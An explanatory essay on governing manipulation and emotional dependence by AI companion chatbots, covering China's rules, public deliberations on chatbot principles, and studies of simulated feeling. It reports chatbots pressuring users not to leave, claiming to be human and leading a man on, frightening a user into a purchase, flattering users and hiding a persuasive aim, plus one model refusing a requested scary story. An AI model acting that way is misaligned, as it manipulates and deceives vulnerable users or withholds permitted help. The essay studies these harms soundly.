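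Like the American state laws, China's rules would still apply if an app changed hands. Users can also read them without relying on a leak, as they had to with Meta's. A company can still set stricter standards of its own.

The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a Talkie user in Canada, even though Talkie's maker also makes Xingye. Latham & Watkins thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to foreign companies offering their services from abroad.

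### Vague terms and exempt chatbots

Companies have to guess what terms such as "excessively" and "emotional dependence" cover. Zhang Linghan told Feng that nobody had set a measurable point at which a chatbot induces addiction or a distressed user needs human help. Developers could make such a rule more precise for their own raters by giving them examples like those in Meta's leaked standards. The state could publish examples too, and would have to if it wanted different companies to interpret the rule the same way.

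Whether the Measures apply depends on the word "sustained." Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has spoken to her smart speaker every day for two years. She asks about the weather and thanks it for the answer. Her questions are practical, but the habit is clearly sustained, and she might miss the voice if it disappeared. If the speaker began asking whether she was lonely, it would be closer to the services the rules cover, though it is hard to say exactly when the rules would start to apply.

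A chatbot that answers questions can also manipulate someone in a single conversation. The woman whom a general assistant frightened about dementia had no continuing relationship with it, so the Measures would probably not apply to her. For the same reason, they would not cover DeepSeek's assistant or Kimi as long as those only answered questions and helped with work. This is the largest gap in the Chinese approach to manipulation, since far more people use general assistants than companion chatbots.

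Dong and Wang (2026), writing in a Chinese law journal, make two further criticisms. The rules don't clearly separate a company that supplies a model from one that builds a companion on it, so the two may dispute who is responsible for manipulative behavior that came from training. The rules also use too few criteria to classify vulnerable people, and Dong and Wang want them to include a user's mental state. The current rules give a healthy 15-year-old a good deal of special protection but none to a 40-year-old with severe depression.

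Phoebe Zhang (2026) argues in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* that the rules deal with misuse only on the surface, and that policymakers should explore how to support people who seek comfort. The users who moved from Doubao to Maoxiang support her point, because they still wanted a companion after one was closed. A rule on manipulation can make companions safer for these users, but it can't give them another source of comfort.

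### Political control in the same article

Article 8 first bars companions from generating content that harms the nation's honor, violates socialist core values or promotes "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that undermine the Communist Party's version. The same regulators enforce these political bans and the ban on manipulation, with the same penalties. Training data must also conform to socialist core values.

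Suppose an old man tells his AI companion that officials persecuted his father in the 1960s, and asks why it happened. The safest reply for the company may be to change the subject or give a reassuring official account that leaves out what he wants to know. That reply could mislead him about something he cares deeply about, which is close to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it, yet the company would have given it to comply with the rules. The state is therefore a poor judge of manipulation that supports its own account of events, as a company is of manipulation that raises its income.

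The rules on dependence and on leaving a conversation are still just as useful. Another government could copy them without the political clauses, and laws in Washington and California already contain similar rules for minors.

The Measures also don't give a model reasons for how it should behave. Anthropic's constitution gives Claude such reasons, in the hope that Claude will apply them to cases nobody foresaw. Article 8 only states what a company's service must not do. If the company turns that into a list of forbidden phrases, the model may refuse to be someone's girlfriend and then accept when the user types that three months have passed. The Measures don't prevent the company from explaining in its training documents that the rule exists to protect users' other relationships.

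## Ask the public: what deliberations say about manipulation and dependence

Unlike most members of the public, companies and governments have their own reasons to influence chatbot users. Since late 2022, several organizations have asked ordinary people how chatbots should behave. Participants mostly wanted honesty, balance and disclosure. Few of the resulting rules deal with manipulation or emotional dependence, although large majorities, when asked directly, worried about children becoming dependent on chatbots.

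### How a thousand Americans wrote a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization that works on public control of technology, produced a public-input constitution and trained a model on it. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they did it:

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced more junk submissions.
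2. Participants voted on short statements through Polis, an online platform, by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The organizers supplied 21 statements to start with. After 30 votes, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the organizers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, which left 275.
3. Software divided the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that would agree, and multiplied the two shares.
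4. They kept the statements with the highest scores, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The result was 75 principles.
5. They trained a language model with these principles by Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares pairs of replies against a written principle and its choices become the training signal.

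The multiplication in the third step protects the smaller group. If 95% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.76. At 99% and 70%, it scores 0.69 and misses the cutoff of about 0.72, even though most people in both groups agree with it. Huang and colleagues set the cutoff so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the constitution Anthropic was then using for Claude. They also trained a second model on Anthropic's constitution and kept everything else the same, so that any difference between the two models would come from the principles.

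### What the public's principles cover

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) contains the public's 75 principles and the 58 that Anthropic had written. None of the 75 mentions manipulation, but six come close. They favor the response that:

- makes it plainest that the user is talking to an AI, without any deception;
- is "least nasty and least leads a person on";
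- "most respects human autonomy";
- is "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans";
- most encourages the user to look at other sources;
- is most likely to promote good mental health.

Big sis Billie, the Meta chatbot that told Thongbue Wongbandue it had feelings for him and assured him it was real, would have conflicted with both the principle on identifying as an AI and the one on leading people on.

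The principles on autonomy and control are harder to apply to how a chatbot talks to its users. Huang and colleagues list the original statements behind these principles, and the one on autonomy appears next to "AI should never control humans" and "The AI should not wish to eradicate humans". The participants seem to have been thinking more about machines taking over than about a companion that says it will lie awake missing Ruth. A rater could apply the autonomy principle to Ruth's companion, but would have to decide how much pressure is too much.

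The principle on other sources would help the woman whom a chatbot frightened into buying a supplement, because a reply that sent her to a doctor would score better. But the principle is about information, so it would do little for Ruth, who relies on her companion for company.

The public's list has no principle against claiming feelings or building a relationship with the user. Anthropic's list had principles against both, in wording close to Sparrow's rules, and another against "manipulative activity". Participants could vote on a similar idea, because the organizers' starting statements included one that the AI "shouldn't act like it has an identity like a human's". The final list has no equivalent apart from the principle on identifying as an AI. Participants gave low support to "AI should have emotion", but someone can dislike the idea of an emotional machine without wanting to forbid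 a chatbot to say it is sad.

Some of the public's principles could even favor Ruth's companion. Under one, the model should choose the friendliest response, and under another, the response most likely to "go along with the flow of conversation". Huang and colleagues did not rank the principles and left the model to decide which should take priority when they conflict.

### How the resulting model behaved

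The model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as the one trained on Anthropic's. It answered 72.3% of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test and 85.6% on school mathematics problems, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the other model. Human raters who chatted with both found them equally helpful within the margin of error. On harmlessness, they slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's principles, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

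The public's model showed less social bias in all nine areas the researchers tested, including disability, which participants had emphasized. It matched the opinions of American groups across the political spectrum 2 to 3 percentage points less closely. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often.

The public's list of principles includes "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while the other model began one about a girl alone at home. A chatbot that avoids scaring people would be less likely to frighten a patient into buying something, but this one also refused someone who asked to be scared. This single exchange can't establish that the principle caused the refusal.

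Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles. Their tests did not cover manipulation or dependence. They used the same training prompts for both models, and suggest that prompts written to suit the public's principles might have worked better. A principle against leading people on can have little effect if few of the training conversations give the model a chance to do so.

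### What people told Meta about humanlike chatbots and romance

Meta asked about these subjects directly in October 2023, at a Community Forum it held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers the 1,545 participants, who came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They answered a survey, read or watched material with arguments for and against 38 proposals, discussed the proposals in small online groups, put questions to experts and answered the survey again. A control group of 1,108 people took both surveys without the discussions.

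The polling firm had interviewed more than 16,000 people to find these participants, so fewer than one in ten spent a weekend taking part. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to match each country's population by characteristics such as age and gender. If the people who agreed to come were more interested in the subject, weighting can't fully correct for that.

The table shows the percentage in favor of seven proposals before and after the discussions.

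| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Let chatbots use the user's emotional cues to offer the greatest support, only if the user is informed | 64 → 68 | 67 → 76 | 58 → 69 | 55 → 61 |
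| Let chatbots use "conversational tactics" to draw out the user's deepest thoughts and feelings, to offer the greatest support, only if the user is informed | 64 → 71 | 56 → 56 | 58 → 66 | 57 → 56 |
| Train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Let informed users use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
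| Let users interact with chatbots in any way they desire within the law, informed or not | 65 → 64 | 50 → 47 | 50 → 48 | 46 → 42 |

Disclosure made the largest difference. In every country, more than half of participants accepted a chatbot that was as humanlike as possible if the user knew, but fewer than a quarter accepted one if the user did not. Participants were considerably more permissive than Sparrow's designers, who had banned humanlike claims outright.

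After the discussions, the most popular option in all four countries was to give users the disclosure when they first register. American support for a reminder in every reply fell from 34% to 19%. Wongbandue's conversation already began with a similar notice, so one at registration would not have helped him much.

Participants were much stricter about romance, and more than 70% in every country wanted chatbots limited to friendship. The discussions moved opinion towards that limit in Brazil, Spain and the United States. In Germany, support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose by more than 11 points, though it remained a minority view.

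### How the wording changed the answer

The last proposal in the table was more popular than the one above it in every country, and in Brazil by 26 points, even though it permits more. It covers every legal use, which in most places includes romance, and it drops the condition that the user is informed, so it should have been less popular, at least among people who care about disclosure. It was probably more popular because it is worded in terms of users' freedom and doesn't mention romance.

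In Brazil, 78% of participants wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, and 64% wanted users to be free to interact with them in any legal way. At least 42% must have supported both, although the two positions conflict because a chatbot trained to refuse romance prevents some legal uses. A company could cite the 64% to defend romantic characters, and a regulator could cite the 78% to justify banning them.

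The proposals on emotion have a similar weakness. They combined the method with a kind purpose, "to offer the greatest potential support", so participants judged both at once. Many who approved of emotional cues would probably have rejected a proposal that let chatbots use signs of loneliness to keep someone in the conversation, as Martin's chatbot did when he was thinking of going to choir practice. The method of reading and using a person's mood is much the same in both cases. The forum therefore provides good evidence that people want emotionally responsive chatbots, but hardly any about which uses of emotion they would reject as manipulation.

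Meta's later forums moved towards AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes one with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, who broadly supported personalized AI within limits. Cohere, Microsoft and several other companies joined the next forum, in November 2025, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. That forum asked 503 people in India and the United States how agents should be used and where they are most valuable, and neither question was about companions.

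### Rules from groups that developers seldom consult

In *STELA*, Google DeepMind researchers Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge conversations instead of statements. They held eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023. The 44 participants came from four overlapping groups (women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people), chosen partly for their history of marginalization in the United States. Each person rated sample chatbot conversations for appropriateness, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again. The researchers turned the comments into 38 rules and compared these with the rules for Sparrow, Claude and Meta's Llama 2.

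They sorted every rule into ten categories, sometimes placing one rule in several. The "honest" category, which covers deception, manipulation and a chatbot misrepresenting itself, accounted for 21% of the classifications for Sparrow, 16% for Claude and 11% for the focus groups. The focus groups put more weight on impartiality, which made up 21% of their classifications, compared with 4% for Sparrow and none for Claude. They also wanted chatbots to cite sources, admit uncertainty and avoid assumptions about the user.

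All four communities in the focus groups agreed with Sparrow's designers that the chatbot should not express personal opinions, preferences or beliefs. But the focus groups' rules hardly touched on formality, the category that includes Sparrow's rule "Do not build a relationship with the user".

The sample conversations explain much of this. Bergman and colleagues chose them to illustrate toxic or hateful speech towards each group, so participants talked about stereotypes and bias. The moderator asked each community at its first session what themes were missing, but people who have just discussed racist stereotypes are likely to think of another kind of prejudice.

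The method looks promising for studying manipulation. In one sample, a chatbot wrongly told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry ruled out a scholarship. A participant remarked that "you just don't want to discourage someone right off the bat", because cost can decide whether a person continues studying. The participant was commenting on how a chatbot influences a decision, although the researchers had not asked about influence.

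### Dependence across seventy countries

The Collective Intelligence Project has since asked many more people about dependence. Its Global Dialogues question roughly a thousand people at a time through an online platform that also collects the reasons for their answers. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds in 2025, with more than 6,000 participants in 70 countries.

Their answers depended on who was using the chatbot. For children, 87% feared emotional dependency and 73% supported actively discouraging attachment. 54% found AI companions acceptable for lonely people in general, but only 17% accepted AI as a romantic partner, and 11% would consider such a relationship themselves. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, 13% thought the risks of a companion for a lonely older person generally outweighed the benefits,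 and nearly a third said it depended entirely on the individual.

These views are closer to the American state laws, which focus on minors, than to China's rules. But the questions were about whether companionship is acceptable, and someone could approve of a companion for an 81-year-old widow without approving of one that pleads with her to keep paying.

Opinion also varied by region, with agreement on a question about AI's effect on personal relationships ranging from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that a single worldwide rule would fail. The regional figures are uncertain, since a round of about 1,058 people in 70 countries averages 15 people per country. Large regional differences are still plausible, because opinion in Meta's forum also differed among its four countries on several proposals.

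Surveys from 2026 suggest people are growing used to these relationships, though the surveys covered experience and expectations, not rules. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults surveyed in May used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. A third of those users considered their AI a friend, and 59% agreed it gave them the support they needed. According to Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026), almost half of young adults in six large economies thought AI romance would make people happier over the next decade, compared with a quarter of those aged 55 and over. Developers should therefore be cautious about treating the 2023 romance figures as a permanent mandate.

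### What developers did with the answers

Anthropic trained a research model on the whole public constitution but did not adopt it for its products. In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, it reported adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. OpenAI went further by changing parts of its Model Spec in September 2025 after its own public consultation. Bergman and colleagues left the use of community rules in training to future research.

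Meta's forum found that more than 70% of participants in each country wanted chatbots limited to friendship, and Meta published the results in April 2024. But its standards, which leaked in August 2025, allowed romantic role-play with adults. Meta had not promised to follow the forum. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), written for the company, said Meta was publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit too. A Meta representative told the news site Democracy Technologies that the company would "figure out how we best bring these types of democratic inputs" into its system.

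Meta could defend its choice by citing the proposal on legal uses, which most Brazilians supported, or by arguing that a majority shouldn't decide what an adult may enjoy in private. Either way, it should explain publicly why its rules on romance departed from such a clear result, and it could do so in the periodic updates it has promised on how each forum affects its decisions.

### Whether the public should write the rule

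The main argument for public rules is about legitimacy. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?*, Laura Weidinger, who co-wrote the Sparrow paper, and Iason Gabriel, both of Google DeepMind, argue that everyone affected by the technology should have a say in its principles. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* adds that affected people should be able to understand why an organization adopted a policy. Meta's users had no say in its leaked standards and could not read them.

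The argument for asking the public is stronger than usual when the subject is manipulation, because the company has a conflict of interest. The public loses no income if chatbots stop making people feel guilty for leaving. People also make these rules in advance, outside any conversation with a chatbot. Ruth might find it hard to log off while her companion is pleading with her, but she could well say no if asked at a calmer time whether it should plead.

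*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective method is a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues reduced that problem by requiring agreement from both opinion groups, but this only protects minorities large enough to form a group. People already dependent on a companion might number 20 in a sample of 1,000. If they were spread across both groups, their votes would barely affect any score, although they have the most at stake.

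A more serious worry is that people rarely notice when they are being manipulated, so they don't think to forbid it. People can often resist a guilt trip they recognize, but they are least able to report the methods that bypass their reasoning. The Collective Intelligence Project found that half of its participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest, while participants distrusted AI companies and worried about corporate manipulation. People who think of manipulation as something companies do may not propose a rule about the chatbot.

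The absence of this principle from the 2023 constitution fits this explanation, but there is also a simpler one. None of the organizers' 21 starting statements mentioned manipulation, flattery or dependence, and companion chatbots were much less familiar then. When the Global Dialogues raised dependence directly, most people had a view on it. The public's silence in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that people don't care, and it gives developers no reason to leave manipulation out of their own rules.

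It does show how much power the organizers have. They decide which dangers the participants will consider when they pick the starting statements, the sample conversations or the phrase "greatest potential support". If the organizer is the company whose chatbot is under discussion, some of the conflict of interest returns.

A better exercise would combine the methods. Organizers independent of the developers could use the eight techniques in Washington's law as starting statements, so that participants didn't have to think of them on their own. Participants could then read conversations like Ruth's and Martin's and mark the reply at which the chatbot went too far, as the focus groups did with hateful speech. Huang and colleagues recommend showing people examples of model behavior and letting them deliberate. Readers of a transcript have an advantage over the person in it because they aren't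 attached to the chatbot, but that distance may also lead them to condemn warmth that Ruth values. The participants should therefore include enough companion users to form an opinion group of their own.

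## Is simulated feeling manipulation?

Developers differ most sharply over whether a chatbot may say things like "I missed you." DeepMind's Sparrow rules forbade such sentences, and Google tries to keep them out of Gemini's conversations with minors. Meta's leaked standards allowed them, and xAI wrote a character that is required to be jealous. Anyone writing a rule about this has to decide whether claiming a feeling is manipulative in itself, or only when the chatbot uses the claim to influence what people do.

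The argument that the claim itself is manipulative has four steps:

1. A chatbot that tells a user it missed them asserts, or at least implies, that it has a feeling.
2. The developer has no good ground for that claim.
3. People respond to the claim even when they know they are talking to a machine.
4. The claim therefore moves them by something other than reasons, which makes it manipulative.

When Ruth says goodnight, her companion chatbot tells her it will lie awake missing her. If she stays because she believes this, she acts on a misrepresentation. If she stays without believing it, politeness or habit has kept her there. Both cases fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which covers misrepresenting information and exploiting biases. Each step of this argument is open to objection.

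### When the feeling belongs to a story

Users of companion apps often name their characters and invent the characters' pasts. An operator can therefore say that the whole relationship is a story and that nobody in it is making claims about the real world, just as an actor who says "I love you" on stage isn't claiming to love anyone.

The defense that a chatbot's expressions of feeling are fiction is a good one when the user has set up the conversation as fiction. It is a poor general defense of companion apps because Replika, for example, has advertised a companion that cares. An operator that presents the caring as real can't then explain "I missed you" as fiction.

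General assistants also make such claims outside any story. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested four 2024 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. Another language model played the user in 960 conversations with each, opening with questions that invited humanlike answers. In one, the user said they felt anxious at parties and asked how the chatbot handled uncomfortable situations. The chatbot replied that it found deep breaths helpful and sometimes stepped outside for a few minutes.

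All four models mainly built rapport, for example by expressing empathy or approving of what the user said. They less often claimed to have a body or inner states. For nine of the 14 behaviors, at least half of the first appearances came in the second to fifth reply, so a rater who checked only opening replies would miss much of what a rule on feelings is meant to catch.

### When the feeling might be real

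Whether language models have experiences is an open question, so calling every claim of feeling false goes too far. But the second step is only that the developer lacks good grounds for the claim. A model trained on human writing can produce "I missed you" whether or not it feels anything, and so can a companion instructed to show affection.

Some claims are false whether or not chatbots have feelings. The model does no work on Ruth's conversation between her messages, so it can't lie awake thinking about her. A developer that takes the uncertainty seriously can train a chatbot to answer honestly, when a user asks, that nobody knows whether it feels anything. Ruth's companion instead claimed a definite feeling without being asked.

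### When the user knows and enjoys it

Many people become attached to chatbots they know are machines. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' own accounts, found that people gave emotional significance to conversations they knew were artificial. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes users who know that a chatbot is programmed and still attribute intentions to it.

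The objection is that there is nothing wrong with simulating feeling. People cry at films without believing them, and nobody accuses the director of the kind of manipulation that calls for a rule. Simulated feeling can also comfort people who have been told they are talking to an AI. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), the chat carried a label stating that an AI system had generated the messages. Participants talked for 15 minutes with a companion, a general assistant that gave no emotional responses, or an assistant that could do little more than arithmetic and grammar. The researchers attribute the relief that companions give mainly to the feeling of being heard.

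But knowing that a chatbot is an AI protects people less than this objection assumes. New York and California both require companion apps to tell at least some users that they are talking to an AI, but two experiments suggest that such notices have little effect.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat them as being in the right. One group saw no banner and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human" throughout. The plain banner had no detectable effect on any measure. Two stronger banners, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, slightly lowered people's trust in it. But people came away just as convinced they were right and no more willing to repair the relationship.

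In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among those who saw no label, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its aim. In every group, 98% or 99% already knew they had been talking to an AI, so the plain label gave them no new information.

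That chatbot used facts to persuade people, so the result doesn't show how people respond to claimed feelings. It does suggest that a useful notice would tell users what the chatbot is trying to do. Ruth already knows that her companion is software, but she may not know whether it has been instructed to keep her talking. Such a notice might still fail to protect people from emotional influence. The warnings about flattery also described the chatbot's behavior, but people still felt just as understood and cared for as before. Ibrahim and Cheng's group suggest that flattery may work through that feeling, which a warning aimed at people's judgment doesn't change.

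Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study media and health, argue in a 2026 opinion paper that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could worsen the distress of those who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Campos-Castillo told The Independent that people confide in chatbots partly because they expect a machine not to judge them, and that this leads to attachment. If so, a reminder that the listener isn't human could reassure them. The argument is not an experimental result, and they want studies of how reminders affect dependence and how to phrase them, as Michigan State University (2026) reports.

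### Warmth and pressure at the end of a conversation

A host who says "Don't go yet" to a guest gives no argument either, and we wouldn't normally call that manipulation. People often influence each other through warmth, so the fourth step needs a reason to treat the chatbot differently from the host.

*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people who work at Google or Google DeepMind, suggests several differences between the host and an AI assistant. It judges relationships between people and assistants by four values taken from human relationships: benefit, flourishing (the chance to develop as a person), autonomy and care. The host really wants the guest to stay, and that gives the guest a reason to stay. An assistant that has no feelings can only simulate this wish. The host will also mind if the guest is annoyed, but the paper points out that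 an assistant can't be hurt by a user's anger or lost trust. The company behind the assistant also has its own interest in the user's attachment.

Manzini and colleagues therefore recommend that developers not deliberately design assistants to create emotional dependence, for example through content that makes users believe the AI missed them. They suggest learning from therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance.

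Companion apps often put emotional pressure on users who say goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had a language model play the user on six popular apps. It said goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times on each app, and two of the researchers classified the replies. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies pressured the user to stay: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, did so.

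Users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in each of three sets that De Freitas and colleagues checked separately. If users of the five apps say goodbye equally often, the apps would respond to a farewell with pressure in between 4% and 9% of conversations.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on 1,161 American adults. Each talked with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, received one of six replies and could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of the replies as if it came from a fictional app and rated how much they would want to stop using the app. That study used a blander neutral reply than the first, "Okay. That's all for now".

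| Reply to the user's goodbye | Share of pressured replies in the apps | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| The user is leaving already | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| The chatbot exists only for the user and needs them | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| The user hasn't answered a question | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
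| The chatbot wants to say "one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one kind of pressure.

The one message in which the chatbot openly claimed to need the user kept people in the conversation no longer than the mildest complaint did, and it made them much more eager to stop using the app. The "one more thing" message, which expressed no emotion beyond a wish to speak, kept people six times as long as the neutral farewell and did not put them off the app. The neutral farewell in the first experiment included the words "I hope you have a calm and peaceful day", which express a hope. A strict rule against claimed feelings would therefore forbid the most harmless of the six messages and might well allow the one most effective at keeping people in the conversation.

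De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity and anger explained why people stayed, but enjoyment and guilt did not. They also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back. In 75% of these, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely. One told a chatbot that had said it feared being alone to take care of itself. This supports the third step, since some people who had decided to leave still felt they should be polite to the chatbot.

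The participants were paid for one conversation with a chatbot they didn't know, so the study can't show how a plea affects someone after a year. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but neither is long enough for anyone to become attached. Guilt may matter more to Ruth than it did to the participants.

### What weeks of conversation do

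*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, run at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers made five versions of one of Meta's open-weight models using a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activations that can be turned up or down. The coldest version was formal and avoided any relationship with users, while the warmest joked, claimed emotions and experiences, confided in users and showed a personal interest in them. Each of 2,028 British adults talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

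In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, people with relationship-seeking versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and finished with a stronger wish for future AI companionship, but their emotional and social health was no better.

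Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one would add one person to that group. This weakens the defense that users knowingly enjoy simulated feeling, because people in this group wanted to continue even as their enjoyment fell. The harm was modest, though, and participants were free to stop talking to the chatbot after the month ended.

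A ban on extravagant declarations would miss much of this effect, because the moderately relationship-seeking version produced the most attachment and the most intense one put people off. On a scale where the moderate version scored 0.5 and the most intense one 1, Kirk and colleagues placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28. Ordinary assistants were probably closer to the level that produces the most attachment than a possessive character like xAI's Ani.

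In the trial, people who used relationship-seeking versions for four weeks also came to believe more strongly, by about 5 points, that AI really is conscious. A single conversation made no clear difference. Chatbots that talk as if they had feelings can therefore shift opinion on an open question without adding any evidence.

A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI gave a more reassuring result for expressive chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day through text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. At equal daily use, people with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than those who typed. But they also used it for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4, so the comparison at equal use leaves out any dependence caused by the extra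 time.

Across all groups, heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Since participants chose how long to talk, this may mean that chatbots isolate people, that isolated people talk to chatbots more, or both. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a smaller trial, assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games. The 183 participants did so daily for 21 days, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarizes the results. It reports that Replika had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships, and that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. A trial this small could have missed a modest effect, but it is evidence against assuming that companion chatbots are addictive for everyone.

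### Four cases

A user asks a chatbot for a story in which a lighthouse keeper says he has missed his wife every day for ten years. The chatbot claims nothing about itself, so the argument fails at its first step. The keeper's grief may make the user cry, but the user asked for a sad story and has no decision to make about the keeper.

**A role-play the user asked for.** Ana's flirtatious sea captain may tell her that he has missed her, because she invented him and knows he is a chatbot character. But by asking for a romance at sea, she didn't agree to have him plead with her to stay when she says she has to get up early. Manzini and colleagues treat consent as valid only if a person is capable of giving it, isn't under someone else's control and knows the relevant facts. They also doubt that accepting terms at first use covers everything that follows.

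**An unprompted "don't go yet".** The user has set up no story and has just said they are leaving. The reply exploits the user's good manners to work against that decision, so it is manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it, even if it delays the user by only half a minute. The same words would be less objectionable if the chatbot had a reason that served the user, such as unsaved work. Whether the chatbot claims a feeling matters little, and "one more thing" is equally manipulative.

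"I missed you" at the start of a conversation is harder to judge. It doesn't interfere with any decision the user is making at the time, but the claim is unfounded and gives them a reason to come back that is unrelated to their own interests. Replacing it with "Welcome back" would take away almost nothing that the user values.

When someone sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person, a chatbot that answers yes makes a claim that its developer knows to be false. Thongbue Wongbandue set out for New York after a chatbot gave him that answer. The developer can't defend the answer by citing uncertainty about whether machines have experiences. It also can't argue that the user knowingly enjoys a simulation, because the user is asking in order to find out whether it is one. El-Sayed and colleagues class this as deception, so the four-step argument isn't needed to condemn it.

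The argument is therefore partly right. Outside fiction, a chatbot that claims a feeling has no grounds for the claim, and people respond to it even when they know that. Whether the claim manipulates them depends on how it affects their decisions. The clear case is a chatbot that pleads with a user not to leave, and a rule against this would also have to cover pleas and hooks that mention no feeling.

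### What would settle the question

Neither of the two large trials isolates the effect of a chatbot claiming to have feelings. Kirk and colleagues increased humor, warmth, confiding and claimed emotion together, and Fang and colleagues did not assign how long people used the chatbot.

*CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) did test the behaviors separately. A language model wrote 2,240 conversations, most of which displayed one chosen behavior, such as claiming an emotion, claiming a desire, claiming a romance with the user, or stating that it was an AI. Raters, 628 in the United States and then 3,646 in four countries, scored the transcripts. Companionship behaviors slightly lowered how much raters liked and trusted the chatbot, and claiming a relationship with the user tended to have the largest effect. In the American study, raters were less willing to rely on the chatbot for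 information when it claimed desires or reminded them that it was an AI, but claimed emotions had no significant effect.

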